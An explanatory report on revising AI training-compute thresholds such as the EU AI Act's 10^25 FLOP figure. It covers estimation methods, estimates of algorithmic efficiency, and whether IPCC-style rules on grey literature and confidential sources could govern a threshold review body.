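# Published literature and confidential industry data in expert review of AI compute thresholds

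## Compute thresholds and the evidence needed to revise them

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal rule applies to an AI model. The rule may be a duty to report, a licence requirement or a ban. The best-known threshold is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). *Beyond Training* (2026) lists that figure as still in force.

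Legislators had practical reasons for choosing training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a developer can estimate it before training starts, that outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve, because the same number of operations produces a better model each year. Whoever revises the threshold needs to know how fast the methods are improving, and much of the evidence on that is unpublished and held by the companies that the threshold regulates.

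This would be a daily problem for a threshold review body, an expert body that recommends or decides changes to a compute threshold. No international body of this kind exists. So far, governments have only an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Finland and Norway lead it, 20 other countries have signed it, and the EU backs it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### Training compute and how to estimate it

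Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a total and not a speed: *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. For a language model the standard estimate needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

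Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains where the 6 comes from. (It shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper.) Running one token through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, and working backwards through the model to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

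Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The shortcut therefore puts its training compute at 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The difference of about 6% hardly matters because regulators work in powers of ten.

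The total can also be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which at its peak performs 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Language model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of the peak. At 40%, about 10,000 of these chips would need 13 weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation, partly because developers may guard the size of a model and of its training data as trade secrets, while the number of chips and the hours they ran reveal less.

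### Why a fixed threshold drifts, and the rule for adjusting it

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields per unit of compute. It rises when researchers find better model designs, training procedures or data. Better data may account for most of the recent gains, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The essay compares two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

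*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures such gains in two ways: as a fall in the compute needed for a given capability, and as a rise in the capability achievable with a given amount of compute. The rise in capability undermines a fixed threshold. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP because models of that size can do something worrying. A developer who trains with 9 × 10^24 FLOP falls outside the rule. A year later, using the same compute and better methods, the developer may have a model more capable than the ones the legislature had in mind and still fall outside the rule.

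The fall in compute supplies the correction. Call the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year the efficiency multiplier; a multiplier of 3 means that a third as much is enough after one year, and a ninth after two. A threshold meant to stay at the same level of capability has to shrink in step:

new threshold = old threshold ÷ (efficiency multiplier)^(years elapsed)

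With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a multiplier of 3, the new threshold is 10^25 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, after one year and about 1.1 × 10^24 after two. A body that met every six months would divide by the square root of 3 and get 5.8 × 10^24 at its first meeting.

The multiplier of 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 analysis of 231 models, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. That is one and a half halvings a year, or a factor of 2.8. It is one of many estimates, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range from 3 to 60. Because the rule raises the multiplier to a power, errors compound. If a body used 3 when the true value was 6, its threshold would be four times too high after two years.

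The arithmetic assumes that the threshold is meant to catch a constant level of capability, which is not the only possible aim. Heim and Koessler give reasons to raise a threshold instead. The models it covers may turn out to pose little risk, and as training gets cheaper, the rule starts to burden smaller developers. Erben and colleagues would rather catch the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time, whatever their capabilities. The training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a threshold with that aim would normally rise. Which aim to adopt is a political choice, but Erben and colleagues still want each review to consider evidence on algorithmic efficiency. They are right, because a regulator who raises a threshold ought to know how capable the newly exempt models are.

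### The evidence a reviewer would want

To estimate the multiplier, a reviewer would want the compute used in each training run, controlled comparisons of old and new methods, the results of failed runs, and the compute used after initial training. Developers have all of this data, but they publish only some of the compute figures for training runs, little about compute used after initial training, and hardly any method comparisons or results from failed runs.

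Training compute per run is the clearest case. Erben and colleagues call reporting it "an unusual practice among developers", but note that any major developer will keep careful internal accounts, given what the chips cost. Meta's disclosures made the Llama calculation above possible. For most leading models, analysts have to guess, and they cannot simply extend a trend line. For example, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis concluding that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Even disclosed figures may not be comparable, because there is no agreed standard for what to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* observes that estimates usually cover only the final run of initial training and leave out test runs and everything that comes later.

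In a controlled comparison, or ablation, researchers train a model with a new technique and again without it, holding all else equal. Little of the public record comes from such comparisons. Gundlach notes in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that most data on algorithmic progress comes from analysing papers. Analysts take models that companies have released, note their dates, scores and probable compute, and infer a rate of improvement.

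*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, is the main public attempt to do better, and it shows how hard the task is. They started from an earlier estimate that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They tested the period's key innovations one by one in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from the literature that innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold.

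Much of the missing gain depended on scale. In experiments, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the European threshold, so estimates between those two levels are extrapolations.

Erben and colleagues call such experiments at the frontier "prohibitively expensive" and ask whether enforcement authorities could pay for some. But developers learn a good deal about large scale from their ordinary work. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale," and some staff at OpenAI presumably know which innovations those are.

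Paino's remark is also the best argument for seeking the results of failed runs. A technique that works in a small model but fails in a large one is evidence that the multiplier is lower than the small experiments imply. Such results are seldom published. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that reports of AI-assisted gains on technical optimisation problems are biased towards successes and therefore hard to generalise from, and there is little reason to expect published training techniques to be different. A legal duty to declare training compute would not necessarily fill the gap. Erben and colleagues reasonably recommend excluding abandoned experiments from the count because they add nothing to the final model, but a declaration that followed this recommendation would omit them.

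Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training), for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore post-training compute, which was reasonable because fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and at most about 14% in a typical case. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

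Post-training can improve a model's capability out of proportion to the compute it uses. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably the same model with extra training in reasoning. That training likely used less than 10% as much compute as the original pre-training. With it, and more time to reason before answering, the score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI argues that periodic updates to a threshold could account for better pre-training if that were the only change. Because post-training also matters, a reviewer needs to know how much compute went to each stage of training, but there is too little public data to estimate even a growth trend. Erben and colleagues found that, of the companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had given details of its methods and compute allocation.

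### Published, peer reviewed, inspectable

A source can be published, peer reviewed or inspectable without being the other two, but arguments about secret evidence often confuse these properties. A source is published if anyone can obtain it, peer reviewed if independent specialists assessed it before a journal or conference accepted it, and inspectable if a reviewer can examine the data, code or documents on which its claims rest.

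The study by Gundlach and colleagues appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and passed peer review for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. For some months it was grey literature, meaning public documents that have not been through journal peer review, such as company reports and preprints. Company figures are often a weaker kind of grey literature. Anthropic has published a multiplier of 3 for post-training, which Epoch AI notes is an "informal estimate" with no reasoning attached. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly guessed that efficiency gains are about 4x a year, but nobody outside the company can check this figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes it beside two research estimates as if the three were independent evidence of the same kind.

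Inspecting the code behind an analysis can reveal errors that reading the paper does not. Parker Whitfill, a researcher who had no part in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, found a bug in its code. Fixing it barely changed the result, but readers know this only because an outsider could examine the code.

Evidence can also be open to inspection without being public. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers, and it has undertaken to keep what it obtains confidential to protect trade secrets and public security, among other things (European Commission, 2025). Its officials can therefore examine developers' records that outside researchers cannot see. Such records are confidential evidence, which here means data or documents that the owner will show only to named people under restrictions.

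Some confidential industry information already reaches public documents informally. Erben and colleagues say that much of their guidance draws on limited data and on "informal discussion with employees of AI companies". Outside reviewers read the drafts and the Commission published the result, but readers have no source to check for the points that came from those conversations.

Open review, in which outside experts and governments can comment on a draft and examine its sources, is meant to prevent that. The question is whether a review can rest on evidence that most of its readers cannot see. Suppose that public studies support a multiplier of 3, but one developer shows a review body internal records that support a multiplier of 10. After a year, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP based on the public evidence and 10^24 based on the private records. A rival company planning a run of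 2 × 10^24 would be covered only if the review body used the private records, which the company could not check. The developer who supplied them also has a stake in the result, and Erben and colleagues warn that companies may time and select their disclosures to influence the threshold. Yet a body that refused to look at the records might set the threshold more than three times too high and have no way of finding out.

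## The IPCC's rules on unpublished sources

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known attempt to have experts and governments review evidence together. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. Governments agree on the scope of its reports, volunteer scientists write them, and experts and governments comment on the drafts. The IPCC does no research of its own, so its findings depend heavily on which sources its authors may use. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI both borrow from its design, and anyone planning a threshold review body would probably start from it too.

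The IPCC has a reputation for relying on peer-reviewed science. Its first chairman, Bert Bolin, wanted the first report, in 1990, to use nothing else, according to *Peer Review* (2022), a book chapter by a lead author of the Sixth Assessment Report. Later reports have also used other sources. *Climate change assessments*, the InterAcademy Council's 2010 review of the IPCC on behalf of the world's science academies, cites a count of the 14,000 references in the Third Assessment Report. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of those in the volume on physical climate science, 59% in the volume on impacts and only 36% in the volume on cutting emissions.

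The 36% is the relevant figure for AI. Much of the evidence on cutting emissions comes from companies that have tried it, and they often have no reason to write it up for a journal. An earlier version of the IPCC's rules gave this as the reason for admitting unpublished material. *Notes on the Informal Task Group on Procedures* (Stocker, 2010) reproduces the passage, which mentions industry journals and "internal organisational publications".

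### Annex 2, step by step

The rules on sources are in Annex 2 of Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work. The current text is IPCC (2013), and the IPCC's fact sheet on literature, revised in January 2024, still refers readers to it.

Authors must give priority to peer-reviewed literature where it exists. They may also use reports from governments, industry and research institutions, but they then have an extra responsibility to check the quality of what they cite. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. Authors may never use blogs, social media, broadcasts or personal communications of scientific results, such as a figure that a researcher gives them over the phone.

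If an author wants to cite a cement company's internal study of its kilns, the chapter team must first judge the study's quality. The author then sends the full reference and a copy to the technical support unit, the small staff that serves each of the IPCC's three working groups, with an English summary if the study is in another language. The study goes into the reference list like any other source. During the review, the scientists who chair the working group must give a copy to any reviewer who asks for one. After publication, the IPCC's secretariat keeps the copy in case somebody alleges an error.

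Appendix A allows authors to use unpublished material that is "available to experts and reviewers" if they can fully justify including it. Annex 2 refers them to Stocker's note, which lists eight questions for judging a source's quality. Several would suit a company's claims about its own training methods: who paid for the work, whether the publisher might have an agenda, whether anyone reviewed it, and why it never appeared in a journal.

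The requirement gives reviewers a right to the document, but not to the data behind it. Before 2011, authors had to report whether the underlying data were public and name one or two people who could tell reviewers more about the source. The present annex includes neither duty. A reviewer could therefore read the whole cement study and be unable to check any of its measurements.

### Who can ask for what

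An IPCC report goes through two rounds of review, and then governments alone review its summary for policymakers in a third round. The rights differ at each stage.

| Stage | Who comments | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Experts, normally for eight weeks | The draft; on request, other reviewers' comments and any cited source that is not publicly available |
| Second draft | Governments and experts, for at least eight weeks | The same |
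| Final draft of the summary | Governments, in writing | The final draft; presumably also cited sources, since the rules count this as a stage of review |
| Approval session | Governments, line by line | Advice from the authors on whether the wording fits the full report |
| After publication | Anyone | The drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, on the IPCC's website |

The IPCC uses the word "expert" loosely, accepting everyone who registers except people who cannot show any relevant qualification. *Peer Review* recounts that some very active reviewers of the Sixth Assessment Report had no scientific affiliation and had published only blog posts and similar material. The report drew 199,630 comments, and its authors had to answer every one. A report on cities is now going through the same steps. Experts could comment on the first draft from 17 October to 12 December 2025, and the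 UK government's notice *IPCC Special Report on Climate Change and Cities* (2026) invited reviewers to register for the second round by 26 June 2026.

For the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, distributing the first draft and then collecting and compiling comments took about four months, and the second draft needed another round of review. A body that revised a threshold every six months could not follow this timetable.

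Each chapter also has two to four review editors, senior scientists who check that the authors deal properly with the comments. The IPCC created the role in 1999 after a dispute over its second report. Governments meeting in Madrid in 1995 had agreed on a sentence about human influence on the climate, and an author then added it to a chapter that had already been through review. Critics falsely accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review, but the rules had never made clear when a review was over.

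Drafts are confidential until the Panel, the assembly of member governments, accepts the report. Reviewers may not quote or distribute them. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts with all the comments and replies. This temporary secrecy protects the authors while they are still forming their conclusions. An AI developer would want the evidence itself to stay secret permanently. Annex 2 does not provide for that, although it does not guarantee the public access to the stored sources either.

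Government delegates approve only the summary line by line, and they must reach consensus on its wording. They do not negotiate the underlying chapters, which remain the authors' responsibility. Line-by-line approval was the part of the process that most concerned the people the InterAcademy Council consulted. Many feared that governments would reinterpret findings for political reasons. The sessions also commonly end with an all-night meeting, which favors large delegations and people with stamina. The scientists can refuse a change that does not fit the underlying report. A government that disliked an estimate of the efficiency multiplier could therefore negotiate its wording in the summary, but could not replace it with its own number.

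### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007, gave a "very high" likelihood that the glaciers of the Himalaya would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The claim was in one paragraph of a 938-page volume on impacts, and the volume's technical summary repeated part of it. The paragraph cited a 2005 report from WWF, the conservation organisation. In January 2010 the magazine New Scientist revealed that the claim came from a 1999 interview with a scientist (Vaughan 2010, *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim*), so an oral remark had become a citable source because it appeared in print.

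The IPCC (2010) expressed regret on 20 January and conceded that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. Its statement referred to "poorly substantiated estimates" but did not mention the year 2035. Christopher Field, the new head of the working group responsible, confirmed that the error was the 2035 claim, according to MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010).

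The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman then asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review. Its committee could reconstruct what had gone wrong because the IPCC had kept every comment and reply. Six experts had reviewed the section in the first draft, and none had criticised it. The second draft drew 12 expert comments, two of them about the claim. David Saltz, of a desert research institute in Israel, noticed that, according to the next sentence, the glaciers would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, and wrote: "You just said it will disappear." The authors left the text unchanged and noted that they had "missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed to measurements suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, and supplied references. The authors replied that they had been unable to obtain them. India's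 government, commenting on the summary for policymakers, asked for a supporting reference or a deletion. The writers reworked the summary, but the claim stayed in the chapter.

The WWF report was public, and two reviewers had found grounds for doubt without special access, but the authors did not follow up their comments and the review editors did not make them do so. The InterAcademy Council therefore judged the rules on unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources to be adequate, but found that authors did not always obey them. It rejected using only peer-reviewed work, because that would have excluded valuable information, including company reports. It recommended that the IPCC specify which types of source were unacceptable, flag grey literature in its reports and encourage review editors to use their authority. Many of the people it consulted thought assessments should not use proprietary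 data, which they classed with blogs and press releases.

The Panel began to act on the review in October 2010 and replaced the old annex with the present one at a meeting in Abu Dhabi in May 2011. The IPCC (2011) announced there that it had "implemented recommendations" on grey literature, but it had rejected the recommendation to flag information from it. Delegates agreed to concentrate on the quality of all sources instead, according to the *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011) of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. The old annex had required a note beside each unpublished source in the reference list. Readers of current reports may have no such warning, which seems a step backwards. The Panel also adopted its first conflict of interest policy at the meeting (IPCC, 2011).

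The meeting also produced a procedure for correcting errors, which explains why the secretariat stores unpublished sources. Anyone can report a suspected error. If the chapter's authors deny the error and a first check does not resolve the matter, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who had no part in drafting the chapter. The procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information available at the time, so investigators must see what the authors saw. A threshold review body that returned or destroyed a developer's records after each decision could not run such a check.

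The new annex would have stopped an author from citing the 1999 interview directly, but not from citing the WWF report, which still counts as a report from an organisation. The outcome would again have depended on whether the authors checked that report. The Anthropic chief executive's guess of 4x a year is a close parallel in AI.

Governments still disagree about the scope of the literature, one of 12 topics the IPCC (2026) proposed for a review of its principles and procedures. At a meeting in Bangkok in March 2026, 19 delegations submitted views. In the compilation of those views (IPCC, 2026), Russia wants peer-reviewed literature to keep its priority. India, Panama and Saudi Arabia want it to be easier to include credible work from developing countries that has not been peer reviewed, and Germany thinks better guidance would be enough, without new rules. In their comments on literature,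 no delegation asks for confidential evidence to be admitted. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) described fixed positions and friction on many topics, and the Panel deferred the matter to future sessions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok*.

### Four pieces of AI evidence under the same rules

Suppose a threshold review body adopted Annex 2 word for word, and its authors wanted to use four items to estimate the efficiency multiplier.

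A system card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. It counts as an industry report, so the authors may cite it. They don't have to lodge a copy, because reviewers can find it themselves, but Appendix A also tells contributors to archive a hard copy of anything that exists only in electronic form. That is sensible, because a company can revise a web document. The authors would have to check any figure they took from the card against the eight questions, and a multiplier given without a method should fail. The rules give too much weight to format, because the authors could not use the same figures if the developer put them in a blog post, however good the analysis was.

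The second item is a preprint, a paper posted before any journal or conference has accepted it. Stocker's guidance, written for two special reports in 2010, lets IPCC authors cite a paper in the first and second drafts if it has been submitted for peer review and the support unit has a copy. For the final draft, they need proof that a journal has accepted it. If the proof does not arrive in time, they must delete the paper and every statement that rests on it alone. Under these rules, a review body could have discussed the preprint by Gundlach and colleagues in its drafts if it was already under submission, but could have kept it in a final report only after its acceptance the following year. The rules are less clear about a preprint that its authors never mean to submit. It would probably count as grey literature, and IPCC authors would have to explain why they trusted it.

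A confidential training log is a developer's internal record of how many chips a run used, for how long, with what settings and with what results. Although the log is unpublished, the authors could cite it just as they could cite the cement study if the developer agreed to give the support unit a copy. But the developer would also have to accept that any reviewer could get a copy on request, and the Fourth Assessment Report had about 2,500 expert reviewers, in addition to the governments.

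An engineer at a rival company could register as an expert, with better qualifications than most, and ask for the log the same day. So could an official from a country whose own developers are trying to catch up. Annex 2 has no category for sources that some reviewers may see and others may not. The body could ask recipients to keep the log to themselves, as the IPCC does with its drafts, but such a promise is hard to enforce among thousands of people in many countries. The delegates in Abu Dhabi had to discuss what "confidential" would even mean under different countries' freedom of information laws. A leaked draft is an embarrassment that passes when the final report comes out. A competitor who has read the log cannot unread it. No developer would volunteer one on these terms, and the authors would have to do without it. (Confidential company data does go into national greenhouse gas inventories,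 for which the IPCC writes the methods, but under different arrangements.)

In the last case, an engineer who has worked on several large training runs tells an author in conversation that the true multiplier is about 6. This is a personal communication of a scientific result, and the authors may not use it even if the engineer is right and agrees to its publication. There is no document to lodge, so a reviewer who asked for the source would get only the author's memory of the conversation. If the engineer wrote a memo describing the runs compared and the method, the authors could submit it as an unpublished document for reviewers to criticize. Under this rule, Erben and colleagues would have had to find a document for every point they took from conversations with company employees, or leave it out.

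The rules exclude evidence that reviewers cannot inspect, not all unpublished evidence. The log and the oral estimate are both unpublished, but the log would be admissible once its owner let reviewers read it.

### The defence of open inspection

Nobody knows in advance who will find a mistake, which is a reason to open the log to more people than the few trusted experts a developer might prefer. Saltz spotted the contradiction in the glacier paragraph after six reviewers of the earlier draft had let the section pass. In AI, an outsider found the bug in Epoch AI's code. *Peer Review* found that even reviewers without any affiliation occasionally caught significant errors. Readers can't rely on journals to catch mistakes beforehand, because referees rarely try to replicate any part of a study.

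Open inspection does not guarantee that errors will be caught. The glacier claim stood for more than two years in a published report, with a public source, before a magazine exposed it. The IPCC's openness also produces more comments than its volunteers can handle well. The same chapter describes two of the three review editors assigned to its author as less than diligent, and calls the task overwhelming for people who also have a day job. These problems are reasons to give reviewers more time and staff, but they don't suggest that fewer reviewers would have caught more errors.

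A stronger objection to adopting this rule is that a threshold review body would have to exclude some of the best evidence available. The IPCC loses little by excluding confidential evidence on the physical climate, because scientists publish most of what matters.

Frontier training logs raise a further difficulty that climate science seldom faces, because reviewers could gain a commercial advantage from seeing them. The people best able to find an error in a log have managed such training runs themselves, and most of them work for the developer's competitors. An open-request rule would give them the log, but a rule that excluded them would also remove many of the reviewers most likely to notice an error.

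## What public evidence shows about frontier training compute and efficiency

If developers don't allow open inspection of their logs, a threshold review body that adopted the IPCC's rules would have to work from the public record. Although the leading companies are secretive, outsiders have estimated the training compute of hundreds of models, and several groups have used those figures to estimate the efficiency multiplier. A reviewer could conclude from this work, with fair confidence, that the compute needed for a given capability at least halves each year, but could not tell whether the multiplier is nearer 3 or 60.

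### Estimating a run that nobody has disclosed

Much of the public research draws on a database kept by Epoch AI. *Estimation*, a guide to the database, explains how Epoch AI's analysts estimate training compute when a developer has withheld the figure. They prefer to calculate it from model size and training data, but use hardware details if those numbers are missing. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its 2020 image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work on a single V100 chip, or the equivalent on many. The analysts assumed that the chip could perform at most 125 trillion operations a second and achieved 30% of that peak (its utilisation), which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

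For some models, researchers know neither the size nor the hardware, so they estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that would normally produce the score of the model they are estimating. Epoch AI did this in early 2025 for 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

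The method assumes that the undisclosed model is about as efficient as the models used to fit the curve. If its developer has a secret technique that doubles efficiency, the estimate will be twice the true compute and does not reveal the technique. Epoch AI therefore tells users to exclude these estimates from any analysis of how scores relate to compute. Reviewers cannot use the method to estimate the multiplier, even though it is the only one that works on the most secretive developers.

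Epoch AI grades each compute estimate by how much the analysts had to guess, whichever method they used. Each grade has a 90% confidence band, and the table shows these bands for a run estimated at 10^26 FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed that level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Grade | Typical basis | Error band | Range for an estimate of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
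| Confident | Developer reports size and data, or everything about the hardware except utilisation | 3 times either way | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | An important detail is missing, such as the number format the chips used | 10 times either way | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | Analysts infer most of the inputs, for instance from press reports | 31 times either way | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

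Estimates from benchmark scores have no separate band, but they presumably belong in the lower two rows. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reporting. A developer in the bottom row could be under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP or 300 times over it.

Financial data are of limited help because a company's total spending does not show the size of any one training run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), for example, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training of released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so it is hard to know how typical that split is.

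The database is also most likely to be missing models far below the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025) used it in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* to forecast how many models fixed thresholds would cover. They warn that Epoch AI's list of notable models includes only models that meet a criterion such as 1,000 citations or a training cost above $1 million, and that it lags releases by some months. If a review body lowered its threshold, the threshold would move into the range where the public count is least complete.

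### What developers disclose

Nobody seems to keep a running count of how many frontier developers withhold their training compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's AI institute, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their largest systems. The two better methods need these figures. As the survey notes, outsiders can still estimate training compute independently, but for these systems they will probably be using the methods in the lower rows of the table.

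*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a rough indication of the share, using datasets that match Epoch AI's compute estimates with benchmark scores. In the widest dataset, 61 of the 89 models had a Confident estimate, but only one of the four highest-scoring models did. Models without any compute estimate are excluded, so these figures overstate disclosure.

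*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the drop, but Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and scores for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also fell. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. AI21 Labs reported using 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

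Energy use would give outsiders a separate check on compute. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that ten of the 13 companies it covers disclose none of the key information on environmental impact.

The Index also shows that companies will sometimes disclose their training compute when asked. For the 2024 edition, Wan and colleagues' team required companies to submit their own reports, and several disclosed theirs for the first time. AI21 later stopped disclosing its training compute, which shows how easily a company can end voluntary disclosure.

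### How researchers estimate efficiency

Nobody outside a developer observes algorithmic efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method of estimating it to how economists measure productivity growth, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. AI researchers similarly measure algorithmic progress as the growth in capability that extra compute doesn't explain, so any error in the compute or capability figures ends up in their estimate of algorithmic progress.

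Epoch AI's 2024 study is the standard example. The researchers compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next token in three standard collections of text. They began with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's error to its size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. To represent better methods, they count a model and dataset of a given size as larger each year. The growth rate that best fits the data is their estimate of the rate of progress.

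The study's preferred model gives a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a multiplier of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. Of about 90 versions of the model tested, the ten that predicted best gave a combined interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or a multiplier of 1.6 to 256 a year. The estimates are uncertain partly because developers tended to adopt better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate statistically.

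The study's data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so it is dated and misses the reasoning models that followed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still pools the study's estimate with three others.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used experiments on small models instead of statistical analysis. Its latest version extrapolates the results to 2023 compute levels and estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year, compared with 22,000 times in the earlier estimate. Two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Switching from LSTMs to early transformers improved efficiency 352 times, and better balancing model size and training data improved it another 3.7 times. Multiplying the separately measured gains from smaller improvements gave 21.7 times, but using those improvements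 together gave only 7.9. A reviewer who multiplied the gains claimed in individual papers could therefore overstate progress almost threefold.

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He used newer models and a simpler method. For each of a series of benchmark scores, he identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then drew a line through these records and measured how steeply it fell. The median line implied a multiplier of 16. An average weighted toward the scores he trusted more implied 57, which he rounds to 60. Individual lines implied multipliers from 2 to 30,000.

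That spread is a reason for caution, and Scher explains its causes. Because the method selects the model that used the least compute at each level, one compute figure that is far too low can determine the whole trend, while a figure that is too high is usually excluded. An early version gave a multiplier of 200 because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for two small models, and Scher found the errors by checking outliers by hand. His overall guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

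Epoch AI published another guess in February 2026. After reviewing the literature, Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, put the multiplier at about 10 once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He added that his answer might differ on another day. A review body should treat this figure as an expert's judgement, not a measurement.

Both higher estimates appeared in informal outlets, Scher's on an internet forum and Ho's in a newsletter. A body that copied the IPCC's ban on blogs would probably have to exclude them, leaving only the lower figures. Yet Scher's analysis has had something close to open review. He published his data and code, and a critic objected that two wasteful training runs, those of Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had driven the result. Scher removed both and got 44 instead of 57, with the median still at 16. The critic withdrew the objection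 but still doubted the method.

### Why the answers run from 3 to 60

Some of the disagreement is noise, but much of it comes from measuring different things. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their data yield very different multipliers for different questions. Improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period, or roughly 3.5 per year. The smallest model from a major developer that could reach a fixed, fairly low score shrank 50-fold. When smaller developers are included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. Over the 26 months from January 2023, when a model first passed that score, these reductions equal annual factors of about 6 and 60.

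The figure of 3.5 describes the average developer, while the figure of 60 describes the model that reached a given capability with the least training compute. Scher's method also follows the models that needed the least compute. He calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier, which is the extent to which better methods help leading developers reach capabilities that nobody has had before. Catching up is easier because a follower knows that the goal is possible and may be able to train on the leader's outputs.

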